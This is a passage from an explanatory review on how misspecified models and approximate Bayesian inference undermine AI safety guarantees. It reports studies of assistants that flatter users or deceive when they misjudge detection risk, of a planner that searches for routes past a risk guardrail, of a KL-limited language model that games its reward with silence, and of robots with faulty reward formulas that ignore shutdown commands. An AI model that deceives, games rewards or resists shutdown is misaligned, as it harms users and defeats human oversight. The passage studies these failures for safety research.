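Changing the question did work in the logistic problem. Wu and Martin dropped the model of the patients' answers and scored each candidate threshold by how many patients it misclassified. With η set by resampling, coverage was 97% with 100 points and 96% with 400. The intervals at 400 points were nearly three times as long as before, and SafeBayes with the same score reached only 62% coverage. Similarly, the robot would ignore gloss and estimate the collision rate directly. That avoids the wrong hypotheses about floors, but it requires data on actual collisions.

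Jewson reviews a broader set of repairs that replace the logarithmic score behind Bayes' rule. That score penalizes a hypothesis without limit for an observation to which it assigns almost no probability, so a few outliers can dominate the result. Other scores limit the penalty. They also change which hypothesis counts as nearest, but the change is small in the oily floor example. If distance means the difference between predicted and actual gloss rates, the tipping point moves from 42% to 45%, and oil that looks glossy 35% of the time is still mistaken for a dry floor.

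Work on choosing η continues, with mixed results. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) applies tempering to causal estimates from observational data, on the view that such studies should always allow for some remaining model error. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a recent proposal to choose η by testing whether data simulated from the tempered posterior resemble the real data. In a standard linear model with known noise, the test gives the same result for every η. With unknown noise and a common default prior, the chosen η is fixed before anyone has seen the data.

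### A posterior that stays uncertain

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the weights on the hypotheses so that their weighted average predicts well, with a penalty for moving away from the prior, instead of searching for a single best hypothesis. Ordinary Bayesian inference in effect scores each hypothesis separately and then averages the scores. The two approaches converge on the same answer if one hypothesis is true, but if none is, the new posterior generally keeps its weight spread over several hypotheses as data accumulate.

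On the oily floor it would settle on a weight of 0.36 for "wet" and 0.64 for "dry", because

0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.1 ≈ 0.35

The predicted risk at speed is then about 1.9%, and the robot slows down. This is the first repair considered here that changes the robot's decision.

But the result is partly luck. The 0.36 is the weight on "wet" that reproduces the gloss rate, and it contains no information about oil. If the oil had looked glossy 20% of the time, the weight would have been 0.14 and the predicted risk 0.8%, so the robot would have driven at speed. The risk estimate still can't exceed 5%. McLatchie and colleagues prove that predictions become calibrated when some mixture of the hypotheses matches the truth. Here a mixture matches the true gloss rate, and gloss is all the robot observes, so the guarantee covers predictions about gloss but not about collisions.

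Their tests on real data are encouraging within those limits. On 5,988 golf putts, the ordinary posterior concentrated on one curve relating distance to success. The new posterior had two peaks, which might mean that the data combine two groups of golfers. On about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, the ordinary posterior's predictive intervals were overconfident at nominal levels above 90%, and the new method's coverage was far better. The theory assumes independent data. McLatchie and colleagues consider computation the most pressing problem, since simple implementations are infeasible for models with many parameters.

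In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, an average scored well on probability even though it predicted the outcome badly, and the good score concealed this. So whether a lasting mixture is an improvement depends on whether the score used to build it reflects the decision at hand.

### Adding more hypotheses

A correct hypothesis needs very little prior probability when the data can distinguish it from the alternatives. If the engineers had included oil in the model, with the correct gloss rate and a prior of only one in a million, "oily" would have become as probable as "dry" after about 60 readings on average.

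However, enlarging a model class doesn't guarantee that it contains a correct hypothesis. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) that when the truth lies outside a model with infinitely many parameters, the posterior also concentrates near the KL-nearest points. Jewson cautions that misspecification remains possible even in some very complex models. Grünwald and van Ommen found that going from 50 variables to 100 made the problem worse, because the class still didn't allow noise to vary from point to point. They note that a class closed under mixtures would avoid the problem. For ordinary regression, that would mean allowing the noise to be any mixture of any number of bell curves, which they consider impractical.

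Engineers can't list every substance that might end up on a floor, so they might add a hypothesis called "anything else". To apply Bayes' rule to it, they have to give it a likelihood, which here means estimating how often a floor with an unlisted substance on it would look glossy.

One option is to set the catch-all's gloss rate at 50%. It then fits better than "dry" or "wet" for any floor that looks glossy between about 27% and 66% of the time, which includes the oil. A better option is to treat every gloss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and let the readings narrow it down. Suppose "anything else" gets a prior of 1%, subtracted from the prior for "wet". If 18 of the first 50 readings are glossy, "anything else" becomes about 350 times as probable as "dry". If only 5 are glossy, as on a typical dry floor, its probability falls to about 0.1%.

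The catch-all also needs a probability of collision, which the gloss readings provide no evidence about. Suppose the engineers assume the worst, that a collision is certain if the robot moves at speed. The predicted risk before any readings is then 1.5%, so the robot starts slowly, but a single matte reading reduces the risk to 0.8% and the robot can speed up. On the oily floor, it would slow down and stay slow. A catch-all is therefore easy to add and works well for a sensor with two possible outputs.

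It still fails if the oil looks like a dry floor. With 5 glossy readings out of 50, the robot treats its observations as evidence against every unknown hazard, including those that would produce exactly the same observations. The engineers could add "a hazard that looks dry" as a separate hypothesis, but no reading would change its probability relative to "dry", as with the theories about next Tuesday. The robot's caution would then depend entirely on the prior.

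Cameras cause a different problem. Suppose an image has a million black-or-white pixels. A catch-all that spreads its probability evenly over all possible images gives each pixel a probability of 0.5. If the "dry" hypothesis gives the actual pixels a probability of 0.51 on average, a single image favours it over the catch-all by a factor of about 10^8,600. This could happen even if "dry" is wrong about the floor, because the hypothesis only has to predict pixels slightly better than chance. The engineers could instead use a neural network trained on many images as the catch-all. But the network might predict pictures of dry floors better than their simple "dry" hypothesis does. Images of safe floors would then favour the catch-all too, and a robot that assumed the worst in response would move slowly everywhere.

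*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026), an economics paper, puts a prior on the size of the model's error. It finds that the posterior's concentration on the nearest value is fragile. The standard argument for concentration assumes that the error is negligible, which is hard to justify in many economic applications. Even when the expected error shrinks towards zero, concentration can fail if the prior leaves enough room for large errors. Such a prior can therefore prevent the robot's false certainty. But the engineers would have to choose how large an error to allow for, and on the oily floor they could not infer from their readings how far the collision rate is from 0.1%.

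## What happens when an agent plans with a wrong model?

In the oily-floor example, the robot's actions did not affect the gloss readings. A planning agent faces two further problems. First, it compares many actions and picks the one with the best predicted result, and that prediction is often too optimistic. Second, its actions determine what it observes next, so a false belief can keep it from observing evidence against that belief.

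### Searching for the best prediction

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among many routes, all with a true collision risk of 2%, twice the engineers' limit. The model's risk estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate.

| Routes compared | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that some route appears to be under 1% | True risk of the chosen route |
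|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 21% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 90% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | almost 100% | 2% |

The guardrail would block a randomly chosen route 98% of the time, but a planner that searches 100 routes has a 90% chance of finding one that gets past it. Engineers who tested the model on random routes would find its estimates unbiased, because the bias comes from the search.

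Exact Bayesian inference with the right prior avoids this. Under a prior in which all routes are equally risky, the posterior risk is 2% for every route, however low the raw estimate. If the engineers wrongly assume that true risks vary by half a percentage point around 2%, Bayes' rule moves each estimate halfway back to 2%. The best of 100 routes then appears to have a risk of about 1.4%, and the guardrail almost always blocks it. But if they also assume that the estimation errors are a fifth of their real size, Bayes' rule hardly corrects the estimates, and the best route appears to have a risk of 0.8%. The protection therefore depends on modeling the estimation errors correctly.

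Wang and colleagues point out that the planner's search also determines which parts of a model matter most. Even if a model is accurate almost everywhere, the search can lead the planner to one of the few places where the model is too optimistic. Training a policy inside the model doesn't remove the problem, since the policy can retain the model's biases even when it no longer uses the model.

### A limit based on imitation

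One way to restrain a planner is to keep it close to behaviour that people trust. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often do this by penalising or limiting the model's KL divergence from a "base policy" that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a limit is unreliable when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator.

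An imitator trained to give a reasonable probability to whatever people do may also give some probability to things people would never do. Suppose the staff who demonstrate routes would never send the robot through a fire door, but the imitator was trained on too few demonstrations to rule this out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that always uses the fire door then has an infinite divergence from the staff, but a divergence of only ln(1,000), or about 6.9, from the imitator.

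Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that after any event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying within a KL limit that is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. The proof pairs each hypothesis about the demonstrators with a copy that behaves identically until the event and then starts maximizing reward. The copy's program is only slightly longer, and it fits all the earlier data equally well. These copies resemble the theories about next Tuesday that made the cautious guardrail block nearly everything. Here they have the opposite effect, because the imitator has to give them some probability, which the agent can exploit.

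More demonstrations barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

One experiment tested for the effect in a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student and another played a teacher, which was trained by reinforcement learning to elicit replies that sounded positive. The teacher had a KL budget, a limit on how far it could diverge from the base model, of 10 or 20 units for a whole conversation. With 20 units, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring software rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence anyway. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained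 teacher to the 20-unit teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-unit teacher 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 units is enough for the trained model to always do something that the model imitating people would do in only one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the trained model's behaviour was probably much further from people's than from the imitator's. The experiment supports only part of the argument. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and silence happened to be simple, whereas the policy in the theorem is simple because it maximizes reward.

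Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the same kind of credible set as the 2024 harm bound. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis assigns to it, and the agent asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. If the true demonstrator is in the set, an agent that stays within a given KL budget of this pessimistic imitator also stays within that budget of the demonstrator. This changes the principle from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". However, the guarantee again assumes realizability, and Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the method because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

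There appears to be no published reply or replication. The nearest later tests apply pessimism to the reward instead of the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained on a pessimistic one did better without it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a scoring model picks one, much as the robot picked a route. It proves that pessimism helps, but in a setting it calls a simplified abstraction. Both results suggest that pessimism can help when some options are overrated, but neither tests whether a pessimistic imitator would work.

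### Beliefs that confirm themselves

An agent with only two actions can still have the second problem. The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined a state in which a wrong model and the behaviour based on it support each other. For a single agent, it has two conditions:

- The agent believes only the hypotheses closest, in KL divergence, to the data that its own behaviour produces.
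- Its behaviour is the best available according to those beliefs.

The first condition requires beliefs to concentrate on the nearest wrong hypothesis, as Berk described, except that the agent's behaviour now affects which hypothesis is nearest. If the model is correct and the data can identify the truth, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's action is the best response to how things really are. If the model is correct but the data are incomplete, the agent can be wrong about the consequences of actions it never tries. If the model is misspecified, the agent can also be wrong about consequences it observes regularly.

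Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, published in February, apply this idea to AI. In their main example, an assistant talks to users who hold false beliefs, and it can either agree with them or correct them. Its model has one parameter, θ. Agreeing earns a reward with probability θ and correcting earns one with probability 1 − θ, so the model can't represent a world in which users often reward both. The best-fitting value is

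θ = (share of agreeing) × P(reward | agree) + (share of correcting) × (1 − P(reward | correct))

Suppose agreeing actually earns a reward 60% of the time and correcting 80%, but an assistant's model assumes the two rates add up to 100%. If the assistant always agrees, it estimates that agreeing is rewarded 60% of the time (θ = 0.6), concludes that correcting would be rewarded only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. If it always corrects, it arrives at θ = 0.2 and keeps correcting. Both states are Berk-Nash equilibria, and an assistant that starts by agreeing more than 75% of the time drifts towards always agreeing, which is the worse of the two.

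In both states, the assistant forecasts its own rewards exactly. It is wrong only about the answer it never gives, so comparing its forecasts with outcomes does not reveal the error. Xu and colleagues' practical criterion for misspecification also misses the error, because it tests whether the model can fit each action separately, and this model can.

Occasional experiments would reveal that the model is wrong. If the assistant corrected a random 10% of users, θ would be 0.56 and agreeing would still look better. But the assistant would expect 44% of its corrections to earn a reward and would see 80% do so. Berk-Nash equilibrium describes an agent that never questions its hypothesis class. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) objects that this lets agents keep models that their own feedback contradicts.

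Xu and colleagues work out what the assistant does in the long run for every combination of rewards:

| Chance of reward | Assistant with a correct model | Assistant with the one-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing below 50%, correcting above | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above 50% | Does whatever pays more | Settles on either, depending on its history |
| Both below 50% | Does whatever pays more | Can alternate without settling |
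| Agreeing above 50%, correcting below | Agrees | Agrees |

This assistant will therefore be honest only if honesty brings more reward than flattery and flattery fails more than half the time. The 50% boundary comes from the chosen one-parameter model, so other wrong models would have different boundaries.

A second model covers deception. Honesty is worth 10, successful deception 100 and detected deception −100, so deception has the higher expected value if the chance of detection is below 45%. Suppose the real chance is 90%, but the agent's hypothesis class contains only values from 0 to 10%. Its estimate stays at 10% however often it is caught, so it expects deception to yield 80 on average but gets −80. If the class contains only values above 45%, the agent stays honest. If the class includes values on both sides of 45%, honesty is stable, but an honest agent never learns the risk of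 detection and might return to deception.

### What the language model experiments show

Xu and colleagues tested six families of language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, in more than 1.5 million interactions. In the first experiment, users made false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct them. It tried to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" and could see its last ten choices and their rewards. The results broadly matched the table. Models rarely agreed with users when only correcting earned a high reward, varied widely when both choices did, and switched between the two most often when neither did.

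A much simpler agent, with no world model, could produce a similar pattern by repeating an answer that earned a reward and switching after one that didn't. With a memory of only ten interactions, even an agent with a suitable model might stop trying the alternative and forget how much reward it had earned. The experiment therefore fits the theory but isn't strong evidence that these models have the misspecified beliefs the theory describes.

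In the second experiment, the researchers used system prompts, the standing instructions to a model, to make it overconfident, pessimistic or undecided about detection. The overconfident models deceived almost every time, even as detection approached certainty, and the pessimistic ones almost never deceived, even when detection was impossible. But the models may have just been following the prompts. A prompt doesn't make a model unable to consider other hypotheses, and the researchers didn't measure what the models believed.

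The mathematics applies more directly to a system with an explicit hypothesis class than to a language model, but the experiments don't show how often such systems would fall into these traps. One advantage of an explicit system is that an auditor can see that the class stops at 10% and ask why. The one-parameter assistant's flaw would be harder to find, because the auditor would have to notice that the model can't represent two answers that both have high reward.

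Xu and colleagues propose making dangerous beliefs impossible, for instance by preventing a risk estimate from falling below a fixed minimum. In an explicit model this takes one line of code, but the right minimum depends on how much the agent could gain. If successful deception were worth 1,000 instead of 100, it would be the better choice up to a detection risk of 90%, so a minimum of 50% would no longer deter the agent. A high minimum also keeps the agent from taking safe actions.

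Some critics of Guaranteed Safe AI object that it checks a fixed plan against a model that may be wrong and ignores how learning will change the agent. They propose calling a system safe if no unsafe action can persist in the long run. This definition addresses a real gap, but checking it requires knowing how the real environment responds to each action, which is what a misspecified model gets wrong. It also covers only the behaviour the agent settles into, so a system could meet the definition and still cause a disaster while it is learning.

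### Correcting for the model's error during use

If a model's errors show up in the agent's observations, the agent can respond by becoming more cautious. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) presents a safety filter for robots that does this. The paper's world models are neural networks with unlabelled internal states, but the method needs only a prediction and a later observation to compare it with.

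At each step, the world model predicts the next internal state. The filter then infers the actual state from the cameras and records the distance between the two as the prediction error. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the state with the worst safety score, and switches to a cautious backup policy if that score is too low. A procedure called adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius to try to keep the share of errors that exceed it near 20%. When an error exceeds the radius, the target rate used to calculate the next radius falls by four percentage points, which tends to widen the radius. Otherwise the rate rises by one point. A cap stops the filter from considering implausible states.

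In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. Under two rival methods, the car crashed. One relied on disagreement among several predictors, which stayed low because they all made the same mistake. The other compared the safety score with an updated version of that score and detected no problem at first, since both versions came from the same wrong model.

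Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the camera images arrived late, the best rival prevented half as many failures as the new filter. When the arm jerked suddenly, the filter based on disagreement also did well. In a simulated task with the same type of arm, the disagreement filter had fewer failures than the new filter under changed conditions, but it often stalled before finishing.

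The formal guarantee is modest. With the settings used on the real arm, it ensures with 75% probability that errors exceed the radius on at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as runs get longer. It also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make the new run different. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the guarantee places no limit on accidents. The safety score is also learned inside the faulty model, and the filter doesn't relearn it when searching for a worse state.

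The filter can react only to prediction errors it has observed. If an oily floor looks exactly like a dry one, the delivery robot may not observe a large error until its wheels slip. The assistant that always agrees would never observe a large error.

### Deference that depends on the model

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to derive a safety property from an explicit model of human preferences. They considered a robot that wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

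Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because they will stop the plan when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and gains if it thinks the plan might be either good or bad.

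People make mistakes, but in this example the robot should still wait if the person decides wrongly less than 46% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, it should wait only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. They also note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself. They left misspecified models to later work.

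*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers preferences from a series of orders. Even with a correct model, the robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that it judges best. With a wrong model, it may refuse reasonable orders from the start. For example, if the delivery robot's model assumes that its owner wants it to go either as fast as possible or as slowly as possible, it will never obey an order to go at a medium speed.

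In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did little harm. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first few orders and checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, it keeps obeying.

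*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives counterexamples in which the robot's reward formula contains a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot learns what a person wants while acting for that person. In the simplest game, the robot has a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which.

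A correctly programmed robot learns about θ from the person's orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the robot calculates the value of the risky option as 2 + 52θ. This is 2 or 54, depending on θ, and the robot prefers the risky option in both cases. It is still uncertain about θ, but that uncertainty no longer affects its decision.

The person can now also give a shutdown command, worth 0, once the robot has started on the risky option. The faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2, so it ignores the command. It can only explain the command as a human error, which its model allows for up to 1% of the time. Half of the faulty robots, or 5% of all cases, face θ = 1 and lose 50, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average is at most −0.6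 and no strategy by the person makes the robot worth using.

A shutdown command that overrides the robot's own decision solves this version. The person orders the safe option and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot has a path to its goal on which nobody can shut it down, it will take that path. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward made working robots shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot expected to lose by shutting down worked only if avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, and failed if avoiding it brought even a small gain.

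Carey also found a case that defeats Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as one and always performs the worse of the two, while the person always chooses the better one. The robot records a perfect match between its predictions and the person's choices, so it passes the test and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

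Later work has added more conditions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI see different things, which gives the AI new reasons to disable its switch. For example, a robot that can see a corridor is clear might not wait for someone who can't see round the corner. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the person is less than fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The proof assumes that both sides share a known prior, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice. *Human Control* (2023) concludes that robots that learn preferences in this way can often fail to follow shutdown instructions properly.

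Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior, the reward formula or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thought it feasible to describe such a system within the same framework but did not construct one.

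## What does approximate inference do to the stated risks?

The agents in the last section had wrong models but calculated with them exactly. Many real systems can only approximate the posterior, which adds errors even when the model is right. These errors are often largest for the rare events that matter most to safety.

### Why exact posteriors are out of reach

The posterior for the wet floor took one line to calculate because there were only two hypotheses. If a robot's model has 300 hidden facts about a building, each true or false, there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations, and Bayes' rule divides by a sum over all of them. The model's structure sometimes makes this sum faster to compute. For example, if each fact depends only on the one before it, software can process the facts in order and finish in a few hundred steps.

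In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, models in which each variable has stated probabilities given a few others. This means that no exact method is fast for every such network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Cooper's proof takes any logical formula, sets each of its variables by a coin toss, and adds an alarm that goes off if the formula comes out true. The alarm's probability is above zero only if some setting of the variables makes the formula true, and nobody knows a way to check this that is fast for every formula.

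An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of ten of the alarm's probability would also settle the question, since it could be zero only if the true probability was zero. An estimate with a fixed absolute error is easy when there is no evidence to account for, because the software can run the model forward a few thousand times and count how often the event occurs. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that this too becomes NP-hard once the model has to account for observations. These results rule out only a fast method that is guaranteed to work for every model, and many practical models are much easier than the hardest cases.

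### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the intractable sum with a search. Engineers choose a family of simple distributions, and software searches it for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. Active inference agents do this when they reduce free energy, which equals the surprise plus that divergence. The simplest common choice is the factorized, or "mean-field", family, which treats all the hidden quantities as independent.

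Suppose the delivery robot has to cross one of two neighbouring corridors that the same machine mops. The robot's model is correct. Given the data, the slipperiness of each corridor has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, on a scale where anything above 2 causes a collision. The two slipperiness values have a correlation of 0.9, because a badly adjusted mop leaves both floors wet. If both follow bell curves, the chance that a given corridor exceeds 2 is about 2.3%, so a robot with a 1% limit on collision risk should slow down.

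The best factorized fit gets both averages right. But it sets each variance to the value that quantity would have if the robot already knew the other one:

fitted variance = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

The fitted variances shrink because the fit can't represent the two floors changing together. If it kept both variances at 1, it would often pair a very slippery corridor with a dry one. The posterior gives such pairs almost no probability, and this form of the KL divergence heavily penalizes a fit that gives them more. A variance of 0.19 means a standard deviation of 0.44, which puts the danger level of 2 at 4.6 standard deviations away. The stated risk is then about 2 in a million, roughly 10,000 times too low, so the robot crosses at speed.

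| Correlation | Fitted variance | Stated chance of exceeding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% (correct) |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.26% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0002% |

The error is even larger for the probability that both corridors are dangerous. The true value is about 1.3%, but the factorized fit gives about 5 in a trillion.

The software can't detect this from the search. The minimum free energy is still 0.83 above the surprise, but measuring that gap requires computing the surprise, and therefore the total that the search was meant to avoid. A family that allowed correlations would give the exact answer here, but a model with a million quantities has about 500 billion correlations. Engineers could also minimize the KL divergence in the other direction, which would restore both variances to 1. The fit would still treat the corridors as independent, so it would put the chance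 that both are dangerous at 0.05% instead of 1.3%.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior instead of fitting a formula to it. In the basic version, the software starts from any hypothesis and proposes a small random change. It scores the old and new hypotheses by multiplying prior by likelihood, which doesn't require the total over all hypotheses. If the new hypothesis scores higher, the software moves to it. If it scores a tenth as high, the software moves with probability one tenth and otherwise stays where it is. As the run gets longer, the share of time spent at each hypothesis approaches its posterior probability.

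Sampling handles the correlated corridors well. Out of 1,000 independent samples, about 23 would have the first corridor above 2. But if a danger has a probability of one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 samples contains it, and the stated risk would then be zero. In a real run, successive samples also resemble each other, so many more are needed.

The chain can also get stuck. Suppose hypotheses about oil hold 5% of the posterior probability, and the chain can reach them from the water hypotheses only by passing through hypotheses a billion times less probable. A chain that starts among the water hypotheses may need around a billion steps to cross, and until then its samples will include no oil hypotheses. Starting several chains in different places may reveal the oil hypotheses, but the share of chains that end up there depends on where they started rather than on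 the hypotheses' 5% probability.

Unlike the factorized fit, MCMC becomes more accurate with more computation, and its errors eventually fall below any chosen level. Nobody can say in general how long that takes.

### When a better approximation did worse

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when an approximation gets close to the exact posterior of a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that proposes distant moves by simulating a sliding particle. For one image classifier, they ran it on 512 specialized chips, using as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

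On normal test images, the near-exact posterior was more accurate than a single ordinary network, an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks, or a factorized variational fit. But it did worst of the five methods tested on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. The posterior may not have been very exact, though. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that the accuracy of the separate chains differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, which suggests the chains were exploring different regions.

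A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), explained the failure. On heavily pixelated images the Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and an ordinary one 69%, although the Bayesian network was over 5% better on normal images. In one set of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black. Black counts as zero, so the weights attached to those pixels never affect a prediction during training. Their posterior therefore equals their prior, and the sampler gives them random values, which disturb the result if a test image has bright corners. Ordinary training pulls unused weights towards zero, so bright corners have little effect on an ordinary network's predictions. Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that keeps weights small where the training images don't vary, and it made the Bayesian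 networks more robust.

The inference worked properly here. The fault lay in the prior, which nobody had meant as a belief about corner pixels. This is a problem for the idea that safety improves as an approximation gets closer to the posterior, because a cruder method can happen to hide the effects of a bad prior. The problem matters less for a model whose variables have a stated meaning. If the delivery robot has never worked below freezing, its posterior for how slippery ice is will also equal its prior. But the engineers would have chosen that prior to express their beliefs about ice, so wide uncertainty would be the right answer.

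### Amortized inference

Amortized inference trains a neural network on simulated pairs of causes and observations. The more probability the network gives the true cause, the better it scores. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, the exact posterior gets the best score. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) notes that real training falls short of these conditions because simulations, computing and time are limited.

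Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured the effect of approximate inference on seven problems, including the spread of an infection and the masses of colliding black holes. They trained on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and checked how often the regions a method reported contained the true value. The test data came from the same simulator, so the model was correct and every error came from the inference. Every method they tested, amortized or not, was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but using many did not rule it out. Averaging five networks consistently reduced it but did not always eliminate it. To limit computation, they inferred at most three quantities at a time, and they expected similar or worse behaviour with more.

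In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) developed "balancing", which changes training to favour estimates that are either calibrated or too cautious. In the experiments, balanced methods often produced such estimates. For simulators too slow to run many times, Delaunoy reduced overconfidence with Bayesian neural networks, using a prior designed for that purpose.

These repairs are meant for data that resemble the simulations. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers train a network on simulated dry and wet floors, with 50 gloss readings from each. The robot then records 18 glossy readings on the oily floor. A simulated floor produces exactly 18 about once in 1.8 million runs, so even a training set of 131,072 runs would probably contain no example. Bayes' rule still gives a probability of about 2.5 in a million that the floor is wet, but the network may return 0.001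 or 0.6, depending on how it happens to interpolate between the low counts from dry floors and the high counts from wet ones.

Oil appears in neither answer, and 0.6 would be the safer mistake. But nobody could predict the network's answer from the prior and the gloss rates, which are the numbers an auditor can read. Kühmichel and colleagues make the same point about real systems. They note that when data differ from the simulations, an amortized estimate may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model, whereas MCMC still targets the model's own posterior. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a network that infers a storm's features from the flooding it causes. For a rare Category 5 storm, the network may assign high confidence to values that underestimate the peak surge, with no sign that anything is wrong.

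Methods for fixing this problem are newer. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) learns a model of how real observations differ from simulated ones. It warns that some methods for making the two match can change what the inferred quantities mean in order to improve predictions. A quantity labelled "wetness" might then no longer represent wetness. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) trains a network to imitate the simulator, then updates the prior with a score that limits the influence of outliers. This method is provably robust to some kinds of bad data, but the network still only approximates the simulator.

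An amortized system therefore brings back the opaque neural network that the explicit model was meant to avoid. The world model is readable, but the guardrail uses a posterior that comes from weights nobody can read. LawZero's Predictor, also a network trained to output posterior probabilities, has the same problem. The explicit model still has one clear benefit over an ordinary network, since engineers can use it to simulate as many test cases with known answers as they like. However, these cases can reveal errors only on the kinds of data that the model can produce.

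### Does more computing power close the gap?

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in LawZero's safety case that the exact posterior is generally intractable, but say the Predictor will approach it as computing power grows. They assume that the share of deployment questions on which the Predictor is wrong by more than a shrinking tolerance falls to zero. They then prove that it becomes increasingly rare for the Predictor to be nearly certain when the posterior is not. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumption is already close to the conclusion. They accept that some questions may still get overconfident answers after any finite amount of training, and they leave measuring this error to future work.

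The assumption is about the questions that come up in use. An agent that searches for the guardrail's errors changes which questions come up, so convergence on a fixed set of questions would not be enough.

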